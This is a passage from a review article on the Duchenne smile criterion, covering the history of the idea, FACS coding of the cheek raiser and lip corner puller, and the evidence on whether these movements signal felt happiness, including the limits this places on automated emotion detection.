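# The Genuine-Smile Criterion: Cheek Raiser and Lip Corner Puller as a Sign of Felt Happiness, and Its Limits in Automated Detection

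## What the genuine-smile criterion claims

The genuine-smile criterion, a rule in the psychology of emotion, holds that a smile shows felt happiness when two muscles act together. The zygomatic major pulls up the corners of the lips, and the outer part of the orbicularis oculi, the ring of muscle around the eye, raises the cheeks and bunches the skin beside the eye into crow's feet. On this view, a smile that moves only the lip corners is polite, posed or a cover for another feeling. The American psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen gave the rule its modern form in 1982, building on an observation that the French physician Guillaume-Benjamin Duchenne had published in 1862.

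Girard, Shandar and colleagues note in *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile* (2019) that social and medical scientists still commonly adopt the rule, as do researchers in affective computing, the branch of computer science that tries to infer emotion from signals such as the face. People in all these fields use it to sort smiles into real and fake. Discussions of affective computing systems often merge the question of whether a trained observer or a program can detect the two movements with the question of whether those movements show happiness. A program could detect the movements correctly every time and still be wrong about whether the person is happy.

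### Duchenne's eye muscle

Duchenne studied the face by passing electric current through its muscles and photographing the result. *Expressing Passions*, an exhibition page from the French national library (BnF), describes how he compared photographs of a fake smile with one of a natural smile and attributed the whole difference to a movement of the lower eyelid. He wrote that the muscle responsible "does not obey one's will", that only true affection, a pleasant emotion, could activate it, and that its stillness during a smile "unmasks false friends". His own method is slightly at odds with this claim, since the current could produce an expression in someone who did not feel the matching emotion.

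Charles Darwin read Duchenne closely and used his photographs. He found that almost everyone could tell the true smile from the false one, though he had trouble identifying the difference. He accepted that the eye muscle mattered but thought it "not, as it appears to me, the whole truth", because the upper lip also rises whenever the lower eyelid muscle contracts. His remark anticipates a modern dispute about how far the eye and the mouth move independently.

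For most of the next century psychologists made little of the idea, because people also smile when they are not happy. In 1924 the American psychologist Carney Landis put volunteers through a series of laboratory situations, several of them unpleasant, and saw a good deal of smiling. If people smile in distress as well as in delight, the smile seems to carry no information about either. The anthropologist Ray Birdwhistell, who studied body movement, later denied that the smile had any fixed meaning apart from its setting. Ekman, in *Facial Expression and Emotion* (1993), recalled that when he began work in 1965 psychologists regarded the face in general as "a meager source of mostly inaccurate, culture-specific, stereotypical information".

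Duchenne's observation suggested that earlier researchers may have found no pattern because they counted all smiles as the same. Frank, Ekman and Friesen, in *Behavioral Markers and Recognizability of the Smile of Enjoyment* (1993), cite experiments in which people smiled about as much in unpleasant situations as in pleasant ones, and in which a person's total number of smiles was unrelated to the enjoyment they reported. The difference appeared only when the researchers separated smiles that used the eye muscle from smiles that did not.

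### Coding a movement without naming a feeling

Making that separation required a way to record exactly what a face does. Ekman and Friesen had published one in 1978, the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which they revised in 2002. A trained coder studies a video and records each visible movement as a numbered action unit, or AU. FACS covers every movement a coder can see and does not assign emotions to them, whereas a rival method devised by the psychologist Carroll Izard covered only the movements he thought relevant to emotion.

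Two FACS units matter for smiles. In AU12, the lip corner puller, which is part of every smile, the zygomatic major draws the lip corners up towards the ears. In AU6, the cheek raiser, the outer part of the orbicularis oculi lifts the cheeks, narrows the eyes and wrinkles the skin at their outer corners. Coders grade each unit from A (trace) to E (maximum), so 6B+12C means a slight raising of the cheeks with a moderate pull on the lip corners. For statistics, researchers usually convert the letters to the numbers 1 to 5, with 0 for an absent action. FACS has special rules for scoring AU6 in strong smiles, because a hard pull on the lip corners pushes up the cheeks even without AU6.

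AU6 corresponds to only the outer part of Duchenne's muscle, the orbicularis oculi. Ekman and Friesen found that most people can tighten the inner part on purpose but not the outer part, so they based the criterion on the outer part alone. FACS codes eyelid tightening separately, as AU7.

A smile with both AU6 and AU12 is called a Duchenne smile, a name Ekman proposed in Duchenne's honour, and a smile with AU12 alone is called a non-Duchenne smile. Both terms describe only muscle movements. The claim that a Duchenne smile shows happiness is a separate hypothesis, and one can reject it and still use FACS.

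### Felt, false and miserable smiles

In 1982 Ekman and Friesen distinguished three kinds of smile. A felt smile is a spontaneous expression of positive emotion. A false smile is a deliberate attempt to convey positive emotion that the person does not feel. A miserable smile openly acknowledges that the person feels wretched and does not intend to do much about it. Paul Ekman Group's *The Science of Smiling*, written for general readers, gives the example of people who watched gory films alone, unaware of the camera, and smiled as they realized how bad the films were.

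Ekman holds that the positive emotions of amusement, relief, pride, sensory pleasure and exhilaration share one kind of smile, and that observers tell them apart mainly from the situation. Even a perfect reading of the smile would therefore not show which of these a person felt.

Ekman and Friesen did not rest the distinction on the eye muscle alone. They predicted five markers of the felt smile:

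- The outer part of the eye muscle contracts together with the zygomatic major.
- The two muscles reach their peak at the same moment.
- The lip corners move symmetrically on the two sides of the face.
- The smile grows, holds and fades smoothly, and its phases are neither as long nor as short as those of other smiles.
- The pull on the lip corners lasts between half a second and four seconds.

By 1993, according to Frank and colleagues, research had confirmed four of the five, while nobody had systematically examined the simultaneous peaks. The support was lopsided, though. The eye muscle had a string of studies behind it. Symmetry and smoothness had a few, and the range of durations had one. (Later researchers returned to timing, mostly to separate posed from spontaneous smiles.)

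Convenience probably contributed to this imbalance too. A coder can judge whether AU6 is present in a single smile. Asymmetry can be extremely subtle, and Frank and colleagues treated duration as a property of a group of smiles, whose lengths cluster more or less tightly, which does not help much in judging a single smile. Krumhuber (2005) found that most psychological research had concentrated on the eye-muscle marker and very little had examined the dynamic ones.

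Popular accounts went further and dropped the other four. Axios' *The muscles that make a smile* (2017) gives only Duchenne's proposal that a faked smile does not engage the eye muscle. A cover story from the Association for Psychological Science reports that most psychologists consider the two-muscle smile "the sole indicator of true enjoyment". The short version also appears in research. *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* (2018) lists duration, symmetry and smoothness among the known clues, but gives as the established rule that a smile counts as genuine only when AU6 and AU12 occur together. Jarrett (2012), in *Most people can fake a genuine "Duchenne" smile*, describes a literature that for years had promised an easy and reliable test.

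Ekman's own popular account is more careful. It keeps asymmetry as a clue to a false smile, along with a fade that is too abrupt or comes in steps, and it mentions that traces of fear or distress may remain in the forehead. It counts the absence of eye muscle contraction as a clue only in slight and moderate smiles. This restriction is important because a broad grin wrinkles the skin around the eyes whether or not the eye muscle contracts.

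The vocabulary changed over the same years. Frank and colleagues replaced Ekman and Friesen's "felt" and "unfelt" smiles with "enjoyment" and "nonenjoyment" smiles, arguing that a large body of evidence now linked the two-muscle configuration to positive emotion. They then used "enjoyment smile" to mean any smile with that configuration. Readers of later papers may take the term as a report of what people felt, when it may mean only that AU6 and AU12 occurred together.

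### The claims inside the criterion

"AU6 with AU12 means happiness" sounds like one claim. Girard, Cohn, Yin and colleagues (2021), in a journal article that shares its main title with the 2019 paper, pulled apart the hypotheses that researchers had attached to the Duchenne smile and tested them on 751 smiles from 136 people. As it is commonly used, the criterion depends on at least five:

1. Happiness produces AU6: people who smile because they are happy raise their cheeks.
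2. AU6 is hard to fake.
3. AU6 is rare in smiles that come without happiness.
4. AU6 is the best single marker, and so adds something that the strength of the smile or its timing does not already supply.
5. All this holds in any context, whether the person is watching a comedy, losing a game or talking to a customer.

Evidence that happiness produces AU6, the cheek raiser, is not necessarily evidence that AU6 indicates happiness. An experiment in which amused people raise their cheeks supports the first claim but doesn't show how often people raise them in pain. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 of every 100 happy smiles include AU6, and so do 70 of every 100 unhappy ones. Happiness would then produce AU6 quite dependably, but an observer who saw AU6 would learn almost nothing about whether the person was happy. Inferring happiness from AU6 requires AU6 to be rare without happiness.

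The criterion also treats a smile without AU6 as not a happy one. This requires happiness to produce AU6 nearly every time. Ekman himself gives reason for caution, because he accepts that people can report an emotion and show bodily signs of it with no visible change in the face.

Duchenne thought nobody could contract the muscle around the eye at will. Ekman claims only that most people cannot contract its outer part on purpose, and he counts it among the "reliable muscles", whose absence from an expression may reveal that it is false. But even a movement that nobody can fake could accompany several feelings. If embarrassment or pain raises the cheeks involuntarily, AU6 will be sincere but will not indicate happiness. Ekman's own findings also suggest that deliberately performing the whole muscle pattern of an emotion can bring on some of the feeling, so someone who manages a full Duchenne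 smile on purpose may come to feel some happiness.

Defenders and critics of the criterion are often arguing about different claims. Sheldon and colleagues (2021), in *Duchenne Smiles as Honest Signals of Chronic Positive Mood*, defend the smile as a signal that evolved to show others that the smiler is habitually happy. Their argument combines two of the claims, that Duchenne smiles express positive emotion and that unhappy people therefore find them hard to produce. They accept that some Duchenne smiles are not honest. A published reply, *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, objects that no single empirical article unanimously supports the idea that these smiles function "solely" as signs of felt positive emotion. This is a fair objection to the strongest claim, that AU6 never appears without happiness, but not to the weaker claim that AU6 makes happiness somewhat more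 likely. Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the research took place, describes the field as split between psychologists who find the Duchenne smile a useful rule of thumb and others who are sceptical.

The 2021 tests contradicted or only weakly supported most of the hypotheses. Eye constriction did carry some information about positive emotion, but that information was not specific to positive emotion, depended heavily on context, and mostly duplicated what other features of the smile showed.

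### What counts as the right answer

Testing these claims requires knowing what the smiling person felt, which nobody can observe directly. Studies therefore use a substitute as the correct answer, or ground truth, and four kinds are common. The first, self-report, comes closest to the feeling. In the recordings that Girard and colleagues analysed, participants rated after each task how "happy, joyful, or amused" they had felt, from 0 to 5, though each rating covered every smile in the task. The second is the situation that prompted the smile. The same participants heard a joke, sang an improvised song, sat while someone threw darts near their head and held a hand in ice water, and a researcher could count the smiles at the joke as the happy ones. But people do not always feel what a situation is meant to make them feel, and viewers of a pleasant film may smile while dreading the gruesome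 one they know comes next. The third is the instruction given, as when an experimenter asks people to feign amusement and compares the result with their smiles at something funny. This shows how a smile came about but not what the person felt while making it. The fourth is observers' judgments of how happy the person looks. In the 2021 tests, eye constriction was more informative about how happy people looked than about how happy they said they were, so a study that relies on observers can make the criterion look better than one that relies on self-report.

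Some studies use AU6 itself to determine which smiles count as genuine. Frank and colleagues showed 80 students smiles from 20 women, told them that exactly half were true expressions of enjoyment, and asked them to identify those smiles. Both smiles from each woman came from films chosen to please her, and the researchers had matched the two for every facial movement except the eye muscle. An answer was correct if it picked out the smile with AU6, so the experiment shows how well people notice a raised cheek. Frank and colleagues assumed that the women were enjoying themselves more during the smiles with AU6, because earlier studies had found that women who showed more Duchenne smiles also reported more enjoyment.

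## How coders tell a raised cheek from the effect of a strong smile

A coder has to decide whether AU6 occurred before anyone can ask whether it means happiness. This is fairly easy in a faint smile but can be very hard in a broad one, because the muscle that pulls up the lip corners also pushes up the cheek, and a lifted cheek looks much the same whichever muscle lifted it.

### The muscles around the eye

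The zygomatic major runs from the cheekbone down to the corner of the mouth. A weak contraction mainly raises that corner. A strong one, according to the Paul Ekman Group, also stretches the lips, lifts the cheeks, makes the skin below the eyes bag and produces crow's feet. In some people it also pulls the tip of the nose down slightly or tugs at the skin near the ears.

FACS divides the orbicularis oculi, the ring of muscle around the eye, between two action units. Noldus, which sells face-analysis software, lists the orbital part, the muscle's wide outer band, under AU6. The palpebral part, within the eyelids, is the muscle of AU7, the lid tightener.

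The outer band lifts the cheeks, narrows the eye and gathers skin inwards towards the eye socket. Perron and Roy-Charland (2013) note in *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles* that the skin below the eye then bags or wrinkles. Crow's feet may appear, but some faces show AU6 without them. The Paul Ekman Group also lists a slight lowering of the eyebrow as a sign.

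AU7 narrows the eye too, mainly by raising the lower lid. UC San Diego's *FACS Visual Reference*, a website that gives the scoring criteria for each unit, lists its signs as a small pouch or bulge in the lower lid and a slight movement of the skin below the eye, upwards or towards the nose, but not a raised cheek. AU6 tends to hide AU7, especially in a still picture, where the coder cannot watch the lid tighten and relax.

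Duchenne judged a smile by the movement of the lower eyelid, which AU7 alone can raise. A polite smile with tensed eyelids could therefore meet his criterion but not that of Ekman and Friesen, who counted only the outer part of the muscle around the eye (AU6) because most people can tighten the inner part (AU7) on purpose. Untrained viewers seem to notice both movements. Perron and Roy-Charland describe an eye-tracking experiment by Manera and colleagues in which viewers looked longer at the eyes than at the mouth, especially when either AU6 or AU7 was active.

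### What a strong AU12 looks like

Frank, Ekman and Friesen, who all defended the criterion, acknowledged in 1993 that a strong AU12 raises the cheek high enough to create many of the bulges and wrinkles that the eye muscle produces, so AU6 often seems to be present when it is not. A weak AU12 changes only the lips.

They therefore predicted that the students in their viewing experiment would recognise AU6 smiles more easily when AU12 was weak. The students chose correctly 67 per cent of the time for smiles at AU12 levels A and B, and 61 per cent at level C. The drop is small, but the set contained no smiles at levels D and E, where the resemblance should be greatest.

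The table compares the signs that Perron and Roy-Charland, the Paul Ekman Group and UC San Diego list for each movement. A dash means none of them lists the sign.

| Visible change | AU6 | AU7 | Strong AU12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheeks rise | Yes | – | Yes |
| Eye opening narrows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skin below the eye bags or bulges | Yes | Yes, in the lower lid | Yes |
| Crow's feet | Sometimes | – | Yes |
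| Skin below the eye moves towards the nose | – | Yes | – |
| Eyebrow drops slightly | Yes | – | – |

Only a lowered eyebrow separates the cheek raiser (AU6) from a strong lip corner puller (AU12). This is probably because the AU12 muscle, the zygomatic major, attaches below the eye and can only push skin up from beneath, while the AU6 muscle circles the eye and can also pull skin down from above. But the lowering is slight, and the brow lowerer (AU4) can also cause it.

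### Scoring a weak smile and a strong one

FACS coders score change from a person's neutral face. For example, under the brow rules, a wrinkle already present at rest counts only if it deepens. Coders also discount any change that another action unit explains. UC San Diego's criteria for AU7 exclude eye narrowing that comes from AU6 or from a strong AU12. According to these criteria, coders are likely to score AU6 as well when AU12 is strong, and AU7 is easier to score separately when AU12 is weak to moderate and AU6 is not evident.

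The 2002 edition of FACS made the criteria for scoring AU6 in the presence of AU12 stricter, according to *Children’s Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing* (Mui, Goudbeek and colleagues, 2016). On its page *Facial Action Coding System*, Paul Ekman Group advises coders to use only this edition, since the 1978 manual is out of print and the techniques have changed. Some smiles once coded as AU6 with AU12 would now count as AU12 alone, so a researcher who compares the rates of Duchenne smiles in a 1980s study and a recent one may be comparing two definitions.

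A coder might compare a woman's smile at AU12 level B with her face at rest, which has faint permanent lines beside the eyes. A pull this weak on the lip corners does not alter the face above the mouth, so any change there must have another cause. If her cheeks have lifted and the lines have deepened, the coder can score AU6 with some confidence, perhaps as 6B+12B. If only her lower lids have risen, and the skin below them has shifted towards her nose, she has added AU7. If the lines look the same as they did at rest, the coder scores 12B alone, even if the lines make the smile look warm.

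Her smile then strengthens to 12D. Her cheeks are high, her eyes have narrowed, the skin below them has bagged and lines fan out from the corners. Lifted cheeks and deeper lines were good evidence of AU6 in the weaker smile, but AU12 alone could produce all of these changes at 12D, so the coder has to look for a sign that AU12 can't produce. A slight drop of the eyebrow would help, provided AU4 is not responsible. Timing would also help, because if the cheeks rise further while the lip corners hold still, a second muscle must be at work, though a coder with only a photograph can't check this. Without such evidence, a strict coder records 12D and a lenient one adds AU6, so the same grin enters one dataset as a non-Duchenne smile and another as a Duchenne smile.

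Electromyography records a muscle's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, so it doesn't rely on judging by sight whether the cheek raiser has contracted or a strong smile has pushed the cheek up. But Frank and colleagues point out that electrodes on the face may draw people's attention to their own expressions.

### How well coders agree

Because the signs overlap, coders are likely to disagree more about AU6 than about AU12. Girard and colleagues found this in BP4D+, the video database that supplied their smiles. Five coders who had passed the official FACS test scored about 15 seconds of each task, frame by frame, and two or more of them scored a subset of the videos. Agreement on intensity, scored from 0 to 5, was S = 0.70 for AU6 and 0.84 for AU12.

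S corrects for the agreement that coders would reach by chance:

S = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means the coders did no better than chance, and 1 means they agreed perfectly. The version Girard and colleagues used suits ordered scales, so a disagreement between B and C lowers the value less than one between A and E. Researchers often call values above 0.60 good and values above 0.80 very good.

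The AU6 figure may overstate how well coders agree on the hard cases. Each person smiled 5.5 times on average, for about six seconds each time, in roughly a minute of coded video. Nearly half of the footage therefore contained no smile, and coders presumably find it easy to agree about a face at rest. A separate figure for strong smiles would be more informative.

Mui and colleagues filmed eight-year-old Dutch and Chinese children as they won and lost a guessing game. A certified coder who didn't know the hypotheses scored the clips with the sound off, and a second coder scored 35 of the expressions again. The intraclass correlation was 0.83 for AU6 and 0.86 for AU12. This statistic estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the expressions rather than from differences between the coders. With 35 expressions, a gap of 0.03 is too small to interpret.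 The results also don't show that these coders outperformed the BP4D+ team, because the two studies used different statistics on different faces.

High agreement also doesn't show that the coders were right, because two people who both mistake the bulge from a strong AU12 for AU6 will agree. In *Cooperativeness as a Personality Trait and Its Impact on Cooperative Behavior* (2024), a study of conversations between young East Asian adults, coders classed the smile in each second of video as Duchenne or non-Duchenne, with an intraclass correlation of 0.917. Their stated evidence for the eye muscle was cheek movement with crow's feet, which a strong AU12 also produces.

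### What hides the eye region

A coder also needs a clear view of the skin around the eye, which hair or glasses can cover. Frank and colleagues warned that permanent bags and lines around the eyes resemble the action of the eye muscle, so older faces, which have more of them, should be harder to score. Their viewing experiment suggests that comparison helps. Students who saw two smiles from the same woman, one with AU6 and one without, picked the AU6 smile 74 per cent of the time. Students who saw only one smile from each woman were right 56 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. Trained coders can similarly compare a smile with the person's neutral face, if the recording includes one.

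Children pose the opposite difficulty. According to UC San Diego's criteria for the brow, a child's forehead may never wrinkle, in which case the coder must rely on movement alone and the movement must be marked. The skin beside a child's eye may not wrinkle either. Software has to read the same patch of skin, so it has many of these problems too.

### Studies that recorded only yes or no

Girard and colleagues note that nearly all research before 2019 sorted smiles into Duchenne and non-Duchenne without recording how strong the cheek raiser (AU6) was, so a trace of AU6 received the same label as a maximal one. The psychologist Daniel Messinger and colleagues had argued that the intensity of AU6 itself carries information about what a person feels, and a yes-or-no label loses that information.

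Most errors in AU6 labels should be strong smiles scored as AU6 when it is absent, because a strong smile can raise the cheeks on its own. In the 1993 study, which used the 1978 rules, smiles scored with AU6 had an average AU12 intensity of 3.07, about level C, while smiles scored without it averaged 1.77, a little under level B. Some of that gap is probably real, because the two muscles often contract together. Some of it may come from coders who mistook a high cheek for AU6, and the labels can't be used to separate the two.

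An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose the eye muscle contracts in 40 per cent of smiles, whether weak or strong, happy or not, so AU6 is unrelated to feeling. Coders read the weak smiles correctly, but in strong smiles they wrongly see AU6 in half of the 60 per cent where it is absent, and so record it in 70 per cent. Suppose also that 80 per cent of happy smiles are strong, against 20 per cent of unhappy ones. The coders will then report AU6 in 64 per cent of happy smiles (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40) and 46 per cent of unhappy ones (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40), an 18-point gap caused entirely by coding error.

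Nobody knows whether errors this large occurred, and the older findings may well hold up under better coding. Researchers can limit this risk by recording AU12 intensity and comparing smiles of equal strength. Frank and colleagues' viewing experiment used pairs of smiles matched in this way, though only 20 of their 44 women had shown such a pair. All 20 pairs were at level C or below, where coders judge the cheek most reliably, so the experiment provides no evidence about broad grins.

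## Evidence that felt happiness produces the combination

The main evidence for the criterion comes from experiments in which researchers gave people something to enjoy and recorded their smiles. Two of the most important came from Ekman's group. One compared women's smiles when they truthfully described pleasant feelings with their smiles when they were hiding distress. The other compared women's smiles during pleasant and unpleasant films. In both, smiles that included the cheek raiser (AU6) matched the women's feelings more closely than smiling in general.

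### Student nurses hiding their distress

In the early 1970s Ekman's group interviewed student nurses twice each, for about three minutes each time. In the first interview the student watched nature films and told the interviewer frankly how she felt. In the second she watched a film of amputations and burns, and had to hide her distress and convince the interviewer that she was enjoying another pleasant film. The interviewer sat with her back to the screen, and a concealed camera filmed the student's face.

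Ekman and Friesen thought that no existing method could tell real from fake enjoyment on these tapes, and they spent eight years developing FACS. *Smiles When Lying* (Ekman, Friesen and O'Sullivan, 1988) then reported the first use of FACS on people who were lying.

The researchers gave the students a reason to lie well by telling them that nurses must hide fear and disgust from patients, and that successful nurses did well at this task. The films also had the intended effect. On a nine-point scale, the women rated their happiness at 7.16 on average in the honest interview and at 0 in the deceptive one, where fear, disgust, sadness and pain each averaged between 4 and 5. Of the 47 recruits, ten admitted during the second interview that the film was upsetting, five made mistakes with the instructions and one refused consent, leaving 31.

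Two scorers, who did not know which interviews were honest, coded the smiles. A "felt happy" smile had AU6 and AU12 and no muscle activity typical of a negative emotion. A "masking" smile had AU12 with a trace of fear, disgust, contempt, sadness or anger, such as a slightly raised upper lip.

The women smiled about as much when they lied as when they told the truth. But felt happy smiles fell from 2.49 a minute in the honest interview to 1.57 in the deceptive one, while masking smiles rose from 0.80 to 1.18. Both changes were statistically significant. This is good evidence for the criterion because the women were trying to look happy when they lied, yet fewer of their smiles had the felt happy pattern.

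The rate in the deceptive interview is harder to reconcile with the criterion. Women who reported no happiness while watching amputations still produced felt happy smiles at nearly two-thirds of the rate in the honest interview. The results for individuals were also weak. Ekman and colleagues counted a woman as a hit if her felt happy smiles fell by clearly more than measurement error. They found 10 hits, one woman who changed in the opposite direction and 20 whom they could not classify. The women counted as hits had not reported stronger feelings than the others.

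The honest interview always came first, because distress from the gruesome film had lingered when the researchers tried the reverse order. If the women had become less lively by the second interview, their total smiling should also have dropped, but it did not drop significantly. The definition of a felt happy smile is a more serious complication, because a smile with AU6 and a hint of disgust counted as masking. The experiment therefore tested AU6 together with the absence of negative signs, and AU6 alone might have distinguished the two interviews less well.

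The psychologist Alan Fridlund asked whether the word "felt" implied that people were always aware of their enjoyment. Ekman and colleagues replied that it did not. They claimed only that these smiles occur most often in circumstances that people would usually call enjoyable, and that distinctive bodily activity typically accompanies them. The nurses' results fit this modest claim better than the stronger one in popular accounts.

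### Women watching films alone

The nurses were smiling at an interviewer, so some of their smiles were probably part of the conversation. In *The Duchenne smile*, by Ekman, Davidson and Friesen (1990), each woman instead watched pleasant and unpleasant films alone and reported what she had felt. The researchers recorded her facial expressions and, from the scalp, her brain activity.

Duchenne smiles occurred more often during the pleasant films than during the unpleasant ones, and they were related to the positive emotions that the women reported. Other smiles were related to neither the kind of film nor the reported emotions. The link to the women's reports is especially important because it ties the smiles to feelings and not only to the kind of film. Ekman and colleagues also describe a matching result from 1980, when Ekman, Friesen and Ancoli found that people watching pleasant films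 showed more smiles with both muscles than smiles of three other types. Only the two-muscle smiles were related to how happy people said they were.

The brain recordings supported the same conclusion. Earlier work had linked positive emotion to greater activity in the left front of the brain. The two kinds of smile differed in the balance of activity between the left and right sides, and the difference was larger in women who reported more enjoyment. This is weaker evidence than the women's reports because it depends on the assumption that left-sided activity marks positive emotion.

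All the participants were women, and the pleasant films probably produced mainly amusement, so the results may not hold for men or for quieter pleasures such as pride and relief. Coders are also more likely to score AU6 in a strong smile, so smile strength could explain some of the advantage of Duchenne smiles.

Other early studies pointed the same way. Ekman and colleagues describe an experiment by Nathan Fox and Richard Davidson in which ten-month-old infants gave more Duchenne smiles when their mothers approached and more non-Duchenne smiles when a stranger did. Only the Duchenne smiles came with greater left frontal brain activity. The result is valuable because babies of that age are unlikely to smile out of politeness. In a study by David Matsumoto, depressed patients showed more Duchenne smiles when they left hospital than when they were admitted, while their other smiles did not change.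 Neither study had participants' own reports of their feelings during each smile, so both inferred happiness from the situation.

### How often amused people raise their cheeks

These studies show that Duchenne smiles become more common when people are happy, but not how many happy people produce one. *Coherence between emotion and facial expression*, a review of laboratory experiments by Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann (2013), gives figures for single amusing events. When people heard a joke, 57 per cent smiled on average, 28 per cent raised their cheeks and 23 per cent did both, so only about 40 per cent of those who smiled produced a Duchenne smile. In another experiment, 82 per cent of people who felt more amused than embarrassed smiled, and 36 per cent showed a Duchenne smile.

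One experimenter got a Duchenne smile from every participant by clowning in front of them. The clowning may have amused them more than a single joke would. The experimenter's presence may also have helped, since Reisenzein and colleagues report that people usually smile and laugh more with others present, especially friends, even when they are no more amused. They suggest that amusement and smiling may match so well even in people who are alone because most humour is social by nature.

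Other studies in the review tested whether people who felt more amused during funny films also smiled or laughed more. The correlations typically ran from 0.32 to 0.57, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Film experiments by Ekman's group, including the 1990 one, reached 0.60 for smiling and reported happiness. But each film contained several funny moments, so these figures do not show whether a particular smile matched a particular feeling.

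Other studies track the same person through several moments to see whether the smile grows with the amusement. Reisenzein and colleagues consider this the most informative measure. Across seven studies, the average correlation within a person ranged from 0.56 to 0.73, which is high for psychology. But these studies mostly measured the pull on the lip corners or asked observers to rate smiling and laughter, so they support a link between amusement and smiling without showing that the eye muscle adds anything.

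The link is much weaker for other pleasant emotions. When people rated how pleasant pictures were, the correlation between their ratings and activity in the smile muscle was 0.36 for women and 0.04 for men. For imagined happy scenes, it was 0.19. The review concludes that even amusement usually produces a smile without raised cheeks.

Newer data show a higher rate of AU6. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) asked 163 Dutch speakers aged 18 to 34 to recall, for each of 22 positive emotions, a time they had felt it. The participants told each story alone to a camera, then chose the few seconds in which they thought they had shown the emotion most intensely. Software coded 3,541 of these clips for 25 facial movements. The researchers kept the 10 movements on which the software agreed well enough with a human coder, including AU6 and AU12.

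AU6 appeared in 90 per cent of the amusement clips and AU12 in 89 per cent. The table compares these figures with those from the review. The first four rows give percentages of people, and the last row gives percentages of clips. A dash means that neither work gives a figure.

| Situation | AU12 | AU6 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing a joke | 57 | 28 | 23 |
| Being tickled | 61 | 24 | 15 |
| Feeling more amused than embarrassed after posing expressions | 82 | – | 36 |
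| Watching a clowning experimenter | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Telling a story about past amusement | 89 | 90 | – |

The high rate in the last row comes partly from the method. Participants picked their most expressive moments, and a clip of two to five seconds gives each movement several chances to appear. The movements may have occurred one after the other, so the figures do not show how often AU6 and AU12 coincided. The software may also have mistaken some strong smiles for AU6.

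In the 2026 study, AU6 was 28 per cent more likely in amusement clips than across all 22 emotions, which implies that it appeared in about 70 per cent of all clips. People often raised their cheeks in stories about many kinds of pleasant feeling, and only somewhat more often in stories about amusement. This fits the criterion's first claim, that happiness produces AU6. But the study included no unpleasant emotions, so it cannot show whether AU6 is rarer when people are unhappy.

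The researchers also tested which movements were unusually common for each emotion. Smiling was distinctive of eight emotions, including amusement, elation, tenderness and sensory pleasure. It was not distinctive of nine others, including pride, relief and gratitude, and five, including awe and admiration, had no distinctive movement. People may still have smiled while talking about pride, but no more than when talking about pleasant feelings in general. Manokara and colleagues suggest that smiling is typical of pleasant states that are exciting and happen in the moment. This goes against Ekman's view that amusement, relief, pride and sensory pleasure share one kind of smile.

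### What the averages show

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) carried out three meta-analyses, which average results across many studies, covering happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The first included only studies that had measured full expressions with FACS, and the average effect size for emotion and expression occurring together was 0.13. It rose to 0.23 when they added partial expressions and other coding methods. In the third, they examined whether a stronger reported emotion came with a stronger expression, and the average correlation was 0.30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise, with happiness in between. They concluded that these emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

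Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, reached the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. They calculated that the link between emotion and expression is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than 76 per cent of the pooled results from earlier meta-analyses of social behaviour and personality. They also objected that the main analyses of happiness left out studies of amusement and studies that followed the same person over several moments, and argued that including these would make the association even stronger.

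Both sides can be right about the size of the effect because they judge it against different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is large for social psychology, but it means the strength of a reported emotion accounts for only about nine per cent of the variation in the strength of the expression. That is enough to show that feelings influence facial expressions, but far too little to infer feelings reliably from a face.

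The objection about amusement matters more for smiles. Feeling and smiling match best for amusement, so leaving it out lowers the average for happiness. Reisenzein and colleagues note that many theorists do not regard amusement as a typical emotion, which is some reason to treat it separately. Ekman, however, counts it among the emotions that the Duchenne smile expresses, so a fair test of his criterion should include amusement but also report it separately, because good results for comedy films might otherwise hide poor results for pride or contentment.

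### A sign of lasting good mood

In *Duchenne Smiles as Honest Signals of Chronic Positive Mood*, Sheldon and colleagues propose extending the criterion from a passing feeling to a person's usual mood. They argue that habitually happy people gain social and health benefits from their good mood and would benefit from recognising and cooperating with one another. A smile that unhappy people find hard to produce would make this possible, because it would be an "honest" signal, meaning one that is difficult to send unless it is true. They add that the ability to make and recognise Duchenne smiles may vary with a person's cultural origin.

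Eva Krumhuber and Arvid Kappas (2022) replied in *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*. They divided the argument into three hypotheses, that the Duchenne smile reliably signals the presence of positive emotion, its intensity, and a lasting good mood. They reread the studies that Sheldon and colleagues had cited for each hypothesis and judged the findings mostly inconclusive, irrelevant, incomplete or misread. They also cited evidence that people often make these smiles on purpose and without positive feelings. They argued that researchers should study how Duchenne smiles affect the people who see them, for example by creating a favourable impression or lifting the viewer's mood.

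Sheldon and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The two articles mostly interpret existing studies, and one of the three hypotheses could be right while another is wrong. The 1988 and 1990 experiments support the idea that positive emotion makes Duchenne smiles more likely. They provide no evidence about lasting mood, because they measured only what women felt during particular films.

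Mike Corcoran, one of Sheldon's co-authors, described a preliminary test of lasting mood in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Participants rated their own well-being and sent in photographs of themselves, and research assistants rated the smiles in 162 faces. Participants in better moods had smiles that looked more genuine and more intense around both the eyes and the mouth, so the results do not show that the eyes matter more. The assistants gave general impressions rather than FACS codes, so a broad grin may have raised their ratings of the eyes.

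A small hospital study, *Are Clowns Good for Everyone?*, separated the two kinds of smile more clearly. It compared ten patients who were cheerful by temperament with ten who were less so, while a clown entertained them. The cheerful patients averaged 8.6 Duchenne smiles and the others 5.3, a significant difference, while the two groups gave similar numbers of other smiles. But the direct test of whether temperament affected Duchenne smiles more than other smiles was not significant (p = 0.11). The cheerful patients may also have enjoyed the clown more, in which case their smiles reflected how they felt at that moment.

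## Whether people can raise their cheeks at will

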